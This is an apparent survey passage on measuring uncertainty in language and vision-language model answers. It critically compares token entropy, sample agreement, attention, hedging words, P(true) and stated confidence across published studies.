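The first part ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, and the second depends only on answer length. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the second part is 0 for a one-token answer, 0.80 for two tokens and 1.53 for twenty. A version that averaged attention over all earlier tokens, including the answer's own, also had an AUROC of 0.722, although that average is little more than one divided by the number of tokens. Nearly all of the improvement over perplexity must therefore come from answer length.

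The original RAUQ has a milder form of the same effect. The first token keeps its full probability, while an attention weight below one lowers the confidence of every later token, so longer answers tend to look less certain. Removing the attention weight also removes this effect, so some of the fall from 0.413 to 0.330 may come from losing information about length rather than about attention.

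## Do hedging words reflect a model's real uncertainty?

Hedging words, such as "possibly" in "This is possibly a beagle", appear in the model's answer itself, so hedging is the easiest of the four signals to collect. Its value depends on how well software can measure the doubt a sentence expresses, and on whether the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

### Counting hedge words

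The simplest measure of hedging is the share of an answer's tokens that appear on a list of hedge words, such as "possibly", "perhaps", "could", "might" and "guess". This assumes each word is one token.

| Answer | Share of hedge words | Doubt about the breed? |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog is possibly a beagle." | 17% | Yes |
| "This is a guess. The dog is a beagle, it is four years old and it weighs twelve kilograms." | 5% | Yes |
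| "The dog is either a beagle or a harrier." | 0% | Yes |
| "Perhaps I could add that the dog is a beagle." | 20% | No |
| "The owner thought it might be a harrier, but it is a beagle." | 8% | No |
| "The dog is a beagle, and the sign said visitors might bring dogs." | 8% | No |

The highest-scoring sentence uses hedging words only to be polite. In the second-to-last answer, "might" reports someone else's doubt, and in the last it expresses permission. In the second answer, one "guess" applies to three claims, and each further claim lowers the share of hedging words, much as filler lowers mean token entropy. Of the nine pairs of a doubtful and a confident answer, counting hedging words puts only two in the right order.

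A better list of hedging words would not fix this. The software would miss "it might be a beagle" if the list left out "might", and it would wrongly flag "either breed is friendly" if the list included "either". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out that the meaning of terms such as "I think" and "probably" depends heavily on context.

### Having a second model judge the answer

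Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give to a claim, going only by the answer's wording. To measure it, they use a second language model, the judge, which extracts the claim and scores its decisiveness from 0 to 1. A good judge would score the polite sentence near 1 and "either a beagle or a harrier" near 0.5.

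How closely a judge model's scores match human ratings depends on the model and its prompt. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) added hedges to 300 short answers and had both judge models and people rate the hedges. The correlation with human ratings was 0.665 for the best combination of judge and prompt, but only 0.210 for Yona and colleagues' original set-up.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human ratings of 1,622 hedged sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. When GPT-5 predicted these ratings with the earlier decisiveness prompt, its root mean squared error was 17 points. A simpler prompt reduced the error to 14. A small model trained on other human-rated sentences had an error of 7 and took about a second to run, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes.

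A judge may also know the correct answer. Given "The capital of Australia is probably Sydney", it might assign a low score because the statement is false, regardless of the hedge. This would raise AUROC, but the improvement would reflect the judge's knowledge rather than the first model's doubt. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore tells its judges to use only the wording and ignore what they know, and it averages the scores of several judges.

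### Hedges, stated numbers and refusals

A researcher can mark a hedged answer right or wrong, but not a refusal such as "I can't tell what breed this is", because it gives no answer. A stated confidence score is separate from the wording and can disagree with it, as in "The dog is definitely a beagle. Confidence: 60."

How researchers treat refusals can greatly change the results. Suppose a model answers 80 questions without hedging, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and refuses another 20. If the researcher leaves out the refusals, the AUROC of the model's wording is 0.5, because all the answers sound equally certain. If the researcher counts refusals as wrong answers with zero confidence, 20 of the 40 "wrong" answers rank below every right answer and the other 20 tie with the right ones. This raises the AUROC to 0.75, even though the model never hedged.

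Yona and colleagues leave refusals out. Tao, Yeh and their co-authors give them zero confidence when computing AUROC but exclude them from ECE. Including refusals in AUROC may explain one of their odd results. With no instruction to hedge, GPT-5-mini's wording had an AUROC of 0.76 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but only 0.54 on NQ-Open, a set of easier ones. The model may have refused more of the hard questions.

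### A study of 80 models

The strongest evidence for hedging as an uncertainty signal comes from a May 2025 comparison of 80 models by Tao and colleagues. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The prompt asked each model for a short explanation, the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge if it was uncertain. They therefore measured token probability, stated confidence and hedging on the same response. Software removed the stated confidence before Llama 4 Maverick judged the hedging.

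Averaged over all models, judged hedging did best, with AUROC and ECE both about 10 per cent better than the next-best method's. The results for individual models are less clear.

| AUROC on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated number | Judged hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.539 | 0.599 | 0.755 |
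| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 84% | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |

Hedging's large lead over stated confidence scores comes from weak models. Among models that got more than 75 per cent of the questions right, stated scores matched or beat hedging in most cases.

According to Tao and colleagues, small models did so well because they often ignored the requested format or left out any sign of confidence, and the judge tended to rate such responses as highly uncertain. Many of these responses were also wrong, so a high uncertainty score did predict errors, but it reflected a failure to follow instructions. The worst cases were never judged, because software dropped any response from which it could not extract an answer or a score. It dropped 17 per cent of responses on average, and up to 5,000 from Qwen3 0.6B.

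The judge's own knowledge may also have helped. Llama 4 Maverick got 79 per cent of the same questions right when the researchers tested it as one of the 80 models. As judge, it saw both the question and the explanation, so it could have recognised many of a small model's mistakes. The check on the judge can't rule this out, because it used statements nobody could verify, such as whether someone's boss owns a blue car. The check did show that the judge ranks "almost certain" above "possible" and "possible" above "unlikely".

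A comparison with repeated sampling also suggests that the judge's scores for small models contain outside information. For Qwen3 0.6B, agreement between ten samples had an AUROC of 0.628, far below the 0.763 for hedging. For Qwen3 32B without reasoning, agreement did better, with 0.817 against 0.705 for hedging. If the judge's scores reflected only the models' own hedging, then hedging would be a better signal of uncertainty than agreement in the smallest model and a much worse one in the largest, which would be strange.

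### An evaluation in which hedging came last

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 methods that need only a model's text, using Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Its hedging method, Ling, uses a fixed set of uncertainty phrases, each with its own confidence score. In the other three verbal methods, the model gives numbers. It gives a confidence after step-by-step reasoning in one, its two best answers with a confidence for each in another, and a probability for each possible answer in the third.

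| Mean AUROC | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases | 0.698 | 0.746 |
| One number after reasoning | 0.722 | 0.758 |
| Numbers for two answers | 0.746 | 0.800 |
| Probabilities over all answers | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Hedging phrases, five samples | 0.790 | 0.782 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.761 | 0.692 |

Hedging had the lowest AUROC of the four methods when each model answered once. Wang and Zhang conclude that verbal expressions of doubt are hard to turn into reliable numbers. Averaging over five samples improved all four methods. Hedging then beat semantic entropy but still trailed the methods based on numbers.

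The choice of models explains the conflict with the 80-model study much better than the type of question does, since hedging also came last on the multiple-choice questions (from TruthfulQA). Tao and colleagues tested earlier versions of Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek's chat model. Averaged over those three, hedging's large lead almost disappears, with an AUROC of 0.736 against 0.727 for stated numbers. Wang and Zhang's closest equivalent to the stated numbers, a single confidence given after reasoning, beat hedging by only 0.012 to 0.023. For models of this strength, the two studies therefore differ by a few hundredths.

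The remaining gap probably has two causes. First, a judge can distinguish many degrees of doubt in free text, while a fixed set of phrases produces many ties, which can lower AUROC. Second, Wang and Zhang included better ways of asking for numbers, such as having the model divide its confidence among several answers, which requires comparing them. Tao and colleagues tested no method of that kind.

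The prompt has a larger effect than either of these. Tao, Yeh and their co-authors tested ten models on SimpleQA, first with a plain question, then with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain. Mean AUROC for hedging was 0.56 with the plain question and 0.68 with the instruction, compared with 0.67 for stated numbers. Results varied widely between models. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, while its stated numbers scored 0.49. GPT-5's rose only from 0.50 to 0.53, although its stated numbers scored 0.72.

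Both large evaluations prompted the models to express doubt. Software that scores hedges in ordinary answers, without such a prompt, is likely to perform closer to chance. This applies to any combined score with a hedging term, including Sanogo and Ardiccioni's.

### Faithfulness to the model's internal doubt

A hedge can fail because the model's internal doubt is a poor guide to its errors, or because the wording does not match that doubt. Yona and colleagues introduced a measure of the match, called faithfulness. For an answer that makes $n$ claims $A_1$ to $A_n$, it is

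$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,\mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i)\,\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is the judged decisiveness and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the share of 20 further samples that do not contradict the claim. If 12 of the 20 samples agree with "beagle" and the rest name another breed, the confidence is 0.6. The flat answer "The dog is a beagle", with a decisiveness of 1, has a faithfulness of 0.6. If the model writes "probably a beagle" and the judge scores that at 0.7, faithfulness is 0.9.

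Faithfulness doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. A model that calls a harrier a beagle in every sample, without hedging, gets a perfect score of 1. If every hedge were faithful, hedging would express sample consistency in words. It would take much less compute, since it would need one answer instead of twenty, but it would also miss mistakes that the model repeats in every sample.

The average of this score depends on how confident a model usually is. If its samples nearly always agree, it can score close to 1 by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight. The result, cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), was between 0.52 and 0.57 for five Gemini and GPT models with a plain prompt. None of the models hedged, though some were far from certain. With an instruction to hedge, the best result was 0.70,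 for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure people and things. GPT-4 reached 0.63 when the prompt also contained examples of good hedging, but the same kind of examples cut Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53.

Later measurements gave similar results. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets and found that the models' wording mostly did not match their confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models typically have a cMFG between 0.5 and 0.7, which it describes as weak alignment.

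Even that description may be too generous, because some policies that ignore confidence score much higher than 0.5. This follows from the score's definition when confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) interprets it the same way.

| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
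|---|---|
| Decisiveness always equals confidence | 1.00 |
| Every answer has a decisiveness of 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness is random between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Every answer is fully decisive | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness is the exact reverse of confidence | 0.50 |

A model that put the same "maybe" before every answer could beat the best score that Yona and colleagues measured. A rise in the score from 0.5 to 0.7 shows that a model hedges more, but not that it hedges in the right places. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is a better test of where a model hedges. Yona and colleagues plotted the two for some of their best results and found only a weak relationship.

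### What prompting and training change

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models tend to give helpful, decisive answers rather than express doubt. One study it covers found that models explained probabilities less often when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious. Hedging therefore depends partly on the tone of a conversation, which may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

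Liu and colleagues found that general instructions to express uncertainty helped only a little. Prompts that told a model to reflect on its own confidence and express it in the answer worked better. These prompts, which another model wrote, improved faithfulness by up to 61 per cent, and human judges preferred the resulting answers in 83 per cent of comparisons.

Methods that adjust a model's confidence to match its accuracy sometimes made faithfulness, the match between its hedging and its internal uncertainty, worse. Calibration and faithfulness conflict when a model makes the same mistake consistently. If a model always identifies harriers as beagles, it should hedge to be calibrated, because it is wrong, but sound certain to be faithful, because its samples all agree. The calibrated hedge is more useful for catching errors.

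Developers can also train a model so that it hedges without special instructions. Tao, Yeh and their co-authors measured the semantic entropy of Qwen3 8B's answers to 200 SimpleQA questions and sorted the questions into five confidence levels. They had other models write sentences to match each level, then trained Qwen3 8B on 8,000 question-sentence pairs.

On NQ-Open, which was not used in training, the AUROC of the model's wording with a plain prompt rose from 0.501 to 0.733, slightly above the 0.725 for semantic entropy. On other SimpleQA questions, it rose only from 0.479 to 0.577, below both the untrained model when told to hedge (0.663) and semantic entropy (0.749). The training signal, semantic entropy, was therefore good on both sets, but the model learned to express it only on NQ-Open.

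Ordinary post-training has a weaker effect on hedging. In the 80-model study, it raised the AUROC of stated numbers for Qwen3 14B from 0.624 to 0.704, but the AUROC of judged hedging rose only from 0.706 to 0.723. For Qwen3 0.6B, the AUROC of judged hedging fell from 0.784 to 0.763.

### Longer reasoning and stated confidence

The confidence levels that models state as numbers are often uniformly high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a study in which they averaged 94 per cent regardless of the quality of the model's explanation. They can be more informative when the model reasons before answering.

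Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave 270 factual and mathematical questions to a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They controlled how long it reasoned, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue if it stopped early. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41 to 63 per cent. Mean confidence stayed at about 95 per cent for right answers and fell to about 80 per cent for wrong ones.

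On the factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning made the model better at judging whether its answers were correct, raising AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Accuracy rose only from 51 to 53 per cent.

Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no internal confidence it can report directly, and has to write out alternative answers first. To test this, they had GPT-4o mini read the reasoning text, list the candidate answers in it and predict which one the first model would choose. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the entropy of this prediction had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the first model's stated confidence.

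The result shows that the text contains a strong signal, but it doesn't rule out that the model has another source. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about particular questions. The prompt also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and one published trace contains "I'm pretty confident about that", so GPT-4o mini may have picked up hedges as well as alternatives. Semantic entropy reached 0.88 from ten short answers with no reasoning, so the model's probabilities already contained information about likely errors that its stated number did not reflect.

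Reasoning also makes hedges more informative. GPT-5's hedges on SimpleQA improved greatly when it used about 1,000 reasoning tokens per question instead of none, whether or not it was told to hedge. Calibration figures can exaggerate this benefit. In the 80-model study, switching on reasoning for Qwen3 14B cut the ECE of judged hedging from 0.247 to 0.084, but it also raised accuracy from 63 to 83 per cent. If the model sounded overconfident at every level, its mean judged confidence must have risen slightly, from about 0.88 to 0.91, and ECE fell because more of its answers were right. AUROC improved only from 0.723 to 0.752.

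### How readers interpret hedges

Yona and colleagues cite a user study in which expressions of doubt made people less likely to rely too heavily on a model's answers. The size of this effect probably depends on the probability a reader attaches to a phrase, and readers differ widely. Tao and colleagues consider both 30 and 70 per cent reasonable interpretations of "I believe the answer is apple".

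Their own data understate this variation. They collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences, five for each sentence, and kept only about a quarter. They discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from the average that reliable raters gave to sentences of the same intended confidence. This removed careless ratings, but also ratings from careful readers who understood a phrase in an unusual way. The small model's typical error of 7 points is measured against this filtered average, so its error for an individual reader would be larger.

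Tao and colleagues suggest predicting a range of interpretations for each hedge instead of a single score. Other researchers have done this for 16 common terms, but it is much harder for the free-form hedges that models write.

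## Which errors does each signal catch, and which pass unnoticed?

An AUROC averages over every kind of error in a test set, so a signal can score well while missing one kind completely. A model may invent an answer because it never learned the right one, as with the made-up cookbook. It may mention a frisbee that isn't in the photograph. It may answer "beagle" in one sample and "harrier" in the next. The photograph may show two dogs, so the question has no single answer. Or the model may have learned that harriers are called beagles, and so give the same wrong answer every time.

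The table shows how each signal should behave in these cases. "Measured" means an experiment supports the entry, and "argued" means only reasoning supports it.

| Error | Token entropy | Disagreement between samples | Attention dispersion | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention from missing knowledge | High, because many continuations are about equally likely (measured, except for citations) | High, because each sample invents something else (measured) | No clear reason to change (argued) | High if the model recognises the gap (measured, but weak) |
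| Claim without visual support | Low if the text alone makes the claim likely (measured) | Low for the same reason (measured) | High, because no patch matches the word (measured for object words in captions) | Low if the text alone makes the claim likely (argued) |
| Unstable answer | High at the word that decides the answer (measured for short answers) | High by definition | No clear reason to change (argued) | High if the wording follows the model's probabilities (measured, but weak) |
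| Ambiguous input | High, because several answers fit (measured) | High, because samples follow different readings (measured for vague pictures) | High or low, depending on whether attention covers one candidate or all of them (argued) | High if the model recognises the ambiguity (argued) |
| Learned falsehood | Low by definition | Low by definition | Low, because attention can fall on the right object (argued, with a few examples) | Low, because the model has no alternative in view (argued) |

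The categories overlap, since an invented answer usually changes from sample to sample. The entries come from different models and datasets, so they don't show which of two signals is better. Attention is the only one of the four signals with direct evidence that it catches claims without visual support, and that evidence doesn't extend to answers to questions. None of the four signals would flag the errors in the last row.

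### Twelve vision-language models on the same questions

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared token entropy, several sampling methods and P(true) on the same questions. It did not test attention dispersion or hedging words. The nearest substitutes were a stated confidence from 0 to 100 and abstention, where the prompt told the model to reply "unknown" if it could not answer confidently.

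The experiments used twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions from five benchmarks at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The sampling methods in the table below used ten more answers at temperature 1. For token entropy, each model wrote one extra answer at temperature 1, and the score was the highest entropy of any token in it.

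| Mean AUROC | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy (KLE) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
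| Abstention | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Token entropy nearly matched KLE on short answers, with two runs of the model instead of eleven. P(true), which also needs two runs, did best on sentences, and KLE did best on long answers.

In the first two rows, a low temperature of 0.1 reduces AUROC on short answers from 0.75 to 0.62. Seifi and colleagues argue that an extra answer is necessary because a different token at any step changes all the later probabilities. That doesn't apply to the first token, so if the answer is a single option number, its entropy at a temperature of 1 can be computed from the original run's logits.

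### Why the best signal changes with answer length

Among the short-answer sets, token entropy scored slightly higher than KLE on the two multiple-choice ones, with AUROCs of 0.79 against 0.78 on ScienceQA and 0.72 against 0.68 on MMMU. KLE scored higher on MM-Vet, which asks for brief answers in the model's own words, with 0.81 against 0.74. The averages are close because they combine token entropy's small lead on multiple-choice questions with its larger deficit on MM-Vet.

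With multiple choice, ten samples give only a rough estimate of probabilities the model has already computed. Suppose the model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.95 on one question and 0.99 on another, with the rest on one alternative. Token entropy is 0.20 for the first and 0.06 for the second. All ten samples will agree 60 per cent of the time on the first question and 90 per cent on the second, and when they agree on both, sample agreement gives both questions the same uncertainty score of zero. On ScienceQA, the ten samples fell into only 1.4 groups on average.

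On MM-Vet the samples averaged 5.6 groups, which creates the opposite problem. As with the short and long answers about Darwin, semantic entropy puts "a beagle" and "a beagle on a beach" in different groups, while KLE still links them at half strength. Semantic entropy scored 0.71 on MM-Vet, ten points below KLE, although both used the same samples and entailment verdicts.

The best evidence that length itself matters is a repeat of the MM-Vet questions with an instruction to answer in detail. Accuracy hardly changed (55.4 per cent before and 54.6 after), but the methods ranked differently. Token entropy's score fell from 0.74 to 0.57 and KLE's from 0.81 to 0.75, while P(true)'s rose from 0.63 to 0.73. A long answer involves many harmless choices of wording, any of which can set the maximum entropy. These choices affect KLE less because it compares meanings. P(true) probably improves because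 a detailed answer contains more to check than a single word.

The instruction also cut the abstention rate from 16.8 to 3.3 per cent, and the AUROC of abstention fell to about chance. Asking for a thorough answer seems to make the model less likely to abstain when it has no answer.

Seifi and colleagues suggest that P(true) leads on sentences because each sentence states one fact, which a single true-or-false verdict can cover. This explanation is doubtful because P(true) also scored 0.72 on long answers, which state many facts. The lead was also measured on only one set of 200 questions. For a single model, an AUROC measured on that many questions has a standard error of about 0.04, as large as the lead over KLE. Averaging over twelve models reduces this error, but all twelve answered the same questions.

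### Larger models are better at checking themselves

P(true) was the only method in the comparison whose mean AUROC clearly improved with model size, rising from 0.66 in models with 2 billion parameters to 0.71 in those with 7 or 8 billion and 0.75 in the largest. KLE stayed between 0.73 and 0.75, and token entropy between 0.67 and 0.68. On long answers from the largest models, P(true) scored higher than KLE (0.76 versus 0.72).

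Checking an answer takes much of the knowledge needed to produce it. A model that can't tell a harrier from a beagle has no basis for rejecting "beagle", but sampling works even in a weak model, as long as its mistakes vary between samples. This would explain why P(true) scored only 0.61 in the smallest InternVL2 model, where KLE scored 0.76. It doesn't explain why KLE doesn't improve with model size. In the Qwen3-VL models, KLE's AUROC fell from 0.73 at 2 billion parameters to 0.68 at 32 billion. Perhaps larger models make fewer mistakes that vary between samples, so a greater share of their remaining errors are consistent ones, which sampling misses.

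Stated confidence uses the same kind of self-assessment as P(true), but the model loses most of that information when it writes out its confidence. Among answers with a readable confidence, 80.7 per cent had the highest possible value, whether they were right or wrong. P(true) uses the probability the model assigns to "true", so it can still distinguish between answers that the model would endorse.

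### How many errors get through

Suppose a system has accuracy $a$ and must keep its error rate below $r$. With a perfect ranking, it could answer every question it gets right and then add wrong answers until they made up a share $r$ of the total. Its coverage would be

$$\frac{a}{1-r}$$

or 1 if this is greater than 1. No method came close to this at a limit of 20 per cent.

| Answer length | Mean accuracy | Attainable coverage | Best achieved |
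|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62% | 78% | 51% (KLE) |
| Sentences | 69% | 86% | 65% (P(true)) |
| Long | 56% | 70% | 36% (P(true)) |

On the 200 sentence questions, the average model gets about 137 right and 63 wrong. With P(true), it can answer 130 of them, and 26 of those answers may be wrong. P(true) therefore misses about two fifths of the model's errors, and the system withholds 33 correct answers. A perfect ranking would let the model answer 172 questions at the same error rate.

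Coverage varies even more among the short-answer benchmarks. On ScienceQA, where mean accuracy is 85 per cent, nearly every method has a coverage above 90 per cent. On MMMU, accuracy is 46 per cent and a perfect ranking would allow a coverage of 57 per cent, but no method averaged more than 20 per cent, and KLE averaged 8. With Qwen3-VL-8B, every token-based and sampling method had a coverage of zero on MMMU, meaning that more than one in five of the accepted answers were wrong at any uncertainty threshold. P(true) reached 27 per cent with the same model, which suggests that checking an answer can expose some errors that resampling repeats.

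Choosing a threshold in advance can also lead to wrong decisions about which answers to flag. Seifi and colleagues fitted one threshold per model and method on a mixture of the benchmarks, then counted how often each method was right to flag an answer as uncertain or leave it unflagged. On ScienceQA, P(true) ranked answers well (0.77), but its decisions were right only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent if it had flagged nothing.

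### Text-only models give a less tidy picture

In June 2026, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues) compared 21 methods on five text-only models. Two measures of agreement, Deg and EigV, had the best average ranks. Both start from the similarity between each pair of samples. Deg is one minus the average similarity, and EigV uses eigenvalues to estimate how many separate meanings the samples contain. With six samples of "beagle", three of "harrier" and one of "foxhound", and no similarity between breeds, Deg is 0.54 and EigV is 3.

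The average ranks are a rough guide. They combine seven metrics, three of which measure calibration and so depend on how each score was converted to a probability. Two others, the areas under the risk-coverage and accuracy-rejection curves, add up to 100 per cent for every method, so including both counts one result twice. The AUROCs on TriviaQA are more informative.

| AUROC on TriviaQA | Mean token entropy | Deg | Semantic entropy | P(true) |
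|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.694 | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.825 | 0.757 | 0.753 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.581 | 0.814 | 0.769 | 0.523 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.590 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0.487 |

These are all short answers, but the order of the methods reverses between model families. Token entropy and P(true) beat agreement in Qwen3 4B, while in both Llama models agreement is far ahead and P(true) is close to chance. So token entropy suits short answers in the InternVL and Qwen-VL models but not in these Llama models. The difference could come from post-training or from how each family words its answers.

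Size alone does not make P(true) reliable either. It did slightly worse in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, and better in Qwen3 1.7B than in either. Ou and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation depends on how well a model can reflect on its own output, an ability they found to be stronger in the Qwen3 family.

Only black-box methods could be used on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, and Deg had an AUROC of 0.573 on TriviaQA. The score would be this low if the samples agreed on nearly every question, whether the answers were right or wrong.

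Letting a model reason before it answers helps agreement more than token entropy on arithmetic. When Qwen3 1.7B reasoned first, Deg reached 0.884 on GSM8K and mean token entropy only 0.657. Samples that reason separately can make different slips and arrive at different numbers, whereas token entropy mostly reflects the wording of the reasoning. (Without reasoning, the model got about 2 per cent of these problems right, so the AUROCs there are too noisy to compare.)

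Agreement does badly on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. In Qwen3 4B, Deg scored 0.483 and P(true) scored 0.636. Two correct programs can look quite different, and an entailment model cannot reliably recognise that they do the same thing. However, HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each figure is uncertain by four or five points.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) supports using sample agreement, with a much larger set of 685,000 long answers that up to 20 text-only models gave to science and arithmetic questions. How often an answer recurred across samples gave the best calibration, while verbal methods were biased and only weakly related to correctness. Instruction tuning also pushed nearly all the probability onto a single answer, as expected from post-training, which made token probabilities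 less useful.

### Questions with no answer

A model may invent an answer to an unanswerable question. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four text-only models 200 questions. Half had known answers, and the other half asked about invented people, diseases and papers, or about the future. Token entropy separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.757. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others in this section, because a model that declines to describe an invented disease has given the right response.

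The study recorded entropy, attention and hedging but never tested the three together. Mason and Anand call hedging a weak signal and give no separate AUROC for it. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.63, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. They left attention out of the main test, but report in an appendix that the attention patterns of different heads were more fragmented for plausible inventions (8.1 on their measure) than for common facts (2.3). These figures are averages with no AUROC, and the distances used to compute them tend to grow with text length, so part of the gap may reflect longer answers.

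Entropy's practical advantage over length was small. If a reviewer checked the 30 per cent of answers ranked riskiest and withdrew the invented ones, accuracy would rise from 75.8 per cent to 87.6 per cent with ranking by length and to 90.2 per cent with ranking by entropy. Checking a random 30 per cent would be expected to raise it to about 83 per cent.

For citations, the signal reversed, and the models wrote invented references with lower entropy than real ones. This may be because a plausible name and year are easy to produce, while a real reference requires specific details. A system that looked up each cited source instead raised accuracy to 91.8 per cent. The paper is also inconsistent about inventions in general. In one caption, plausible fabrications have high entropy, while in another, fabricated answers have lower entropy than real ones.

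Stated confidence did worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36. It was mostly better than chance in the 80-model study, so the reversal is probably due largely to the questions, many of which were written to provoke confident, made-up answers.

Mason and Anand also prove a limit that helps explain why every signal misses some errors. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline if it doesn't. But a model whose output depends only on the question will respond with the same probabilities in both cases, so it can't be reliably right in both. Token entropy is also the same in both cases, because it is calculated from those probabilities. Only outside information can distinguish the two cases, and Mason and Anand list access to it as a separate requirement.

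### Confident errors and hidden states

Confident errors are more or less common depending on which signal defines confidence and how hard the questions are. In some of the datasets used to test semantic energy, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B's zero coverage on MMMU means that more than 20 per cent of its most certain answers were wrong. Both figures come from hard or deliberately chosen questions. On an easy set such as ScienceQA, confident errors are rare enough that nearly every method reaches almost full coverage.

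A model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer, might reveal errors that its output doesn't. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, then had the model continue. They tested four small text-only models, one of them both with and without reasoning.

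A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case, and above 0.91 on error types missing from its training data. The best token-level signal reached only 0.57 to 0.69. No model hedged in any of its 258 attempts when run without reasoning. When asked to rate their confidence, the models used only the two ends of the scale, and answers at both ends were wrong about equally often.

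But the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The hidden states reflected the presence of an error in the context, but this had no visible relation to whether the model recovered from it.

This last result is weaker than it looks because it rests on few cases. The 258 attempts cover three conditions with 86 problems each, and the models solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the problems even without a planted error. At most about 27 problems per model could therefore have gone from right to wrong, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.07 or more. The five AUROCs average 0.50, which makes a strong effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

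The probe was also trained to recognise planted errors rather than to predict wrong answers. A probe trained on final correctness might do better, just as a classifier trained on labelled examples was able to detect hallucinated objects from LLaVA's attention.

Either way, the experiment gives little reason to think that learned falsehoods can be detected. A wrong sum in the context conflicts with arithmetic the model can do, and its hidden states can reflect that conflict. But if a model has learned that harriers are beagles, "beagle" conflicts with nothing it has learned, so there is no conflict for its hidden states to reflect.

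### Do the signals miss the same errors?

Two signals with the same AUROC may miss the same errors or different ones. Suppose each flags 60 out of 100 wrong answers. If they flag the same 60, using both still misses 40. If each flags wrong answers independently of the other, using both misses about 16, which is 40 per cent of 40.

The correlation between two signals among wrong answers is what matters for judging whether one catches errors the other misses. Their correlation over all answers is of little use for this, because it can be strong just because both signals are high on hard questions.

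No published study appears to have measured the correlations between all four signals, on wrong answers or any others. Mason and Anand report a correlation of 0.762, but it is between different models' token entropies on the same questions, and shows that entropy tended to be high on similar questions across models. The correlation fell to 0.36 with a more varied set of models and only the five most probable tokens available.

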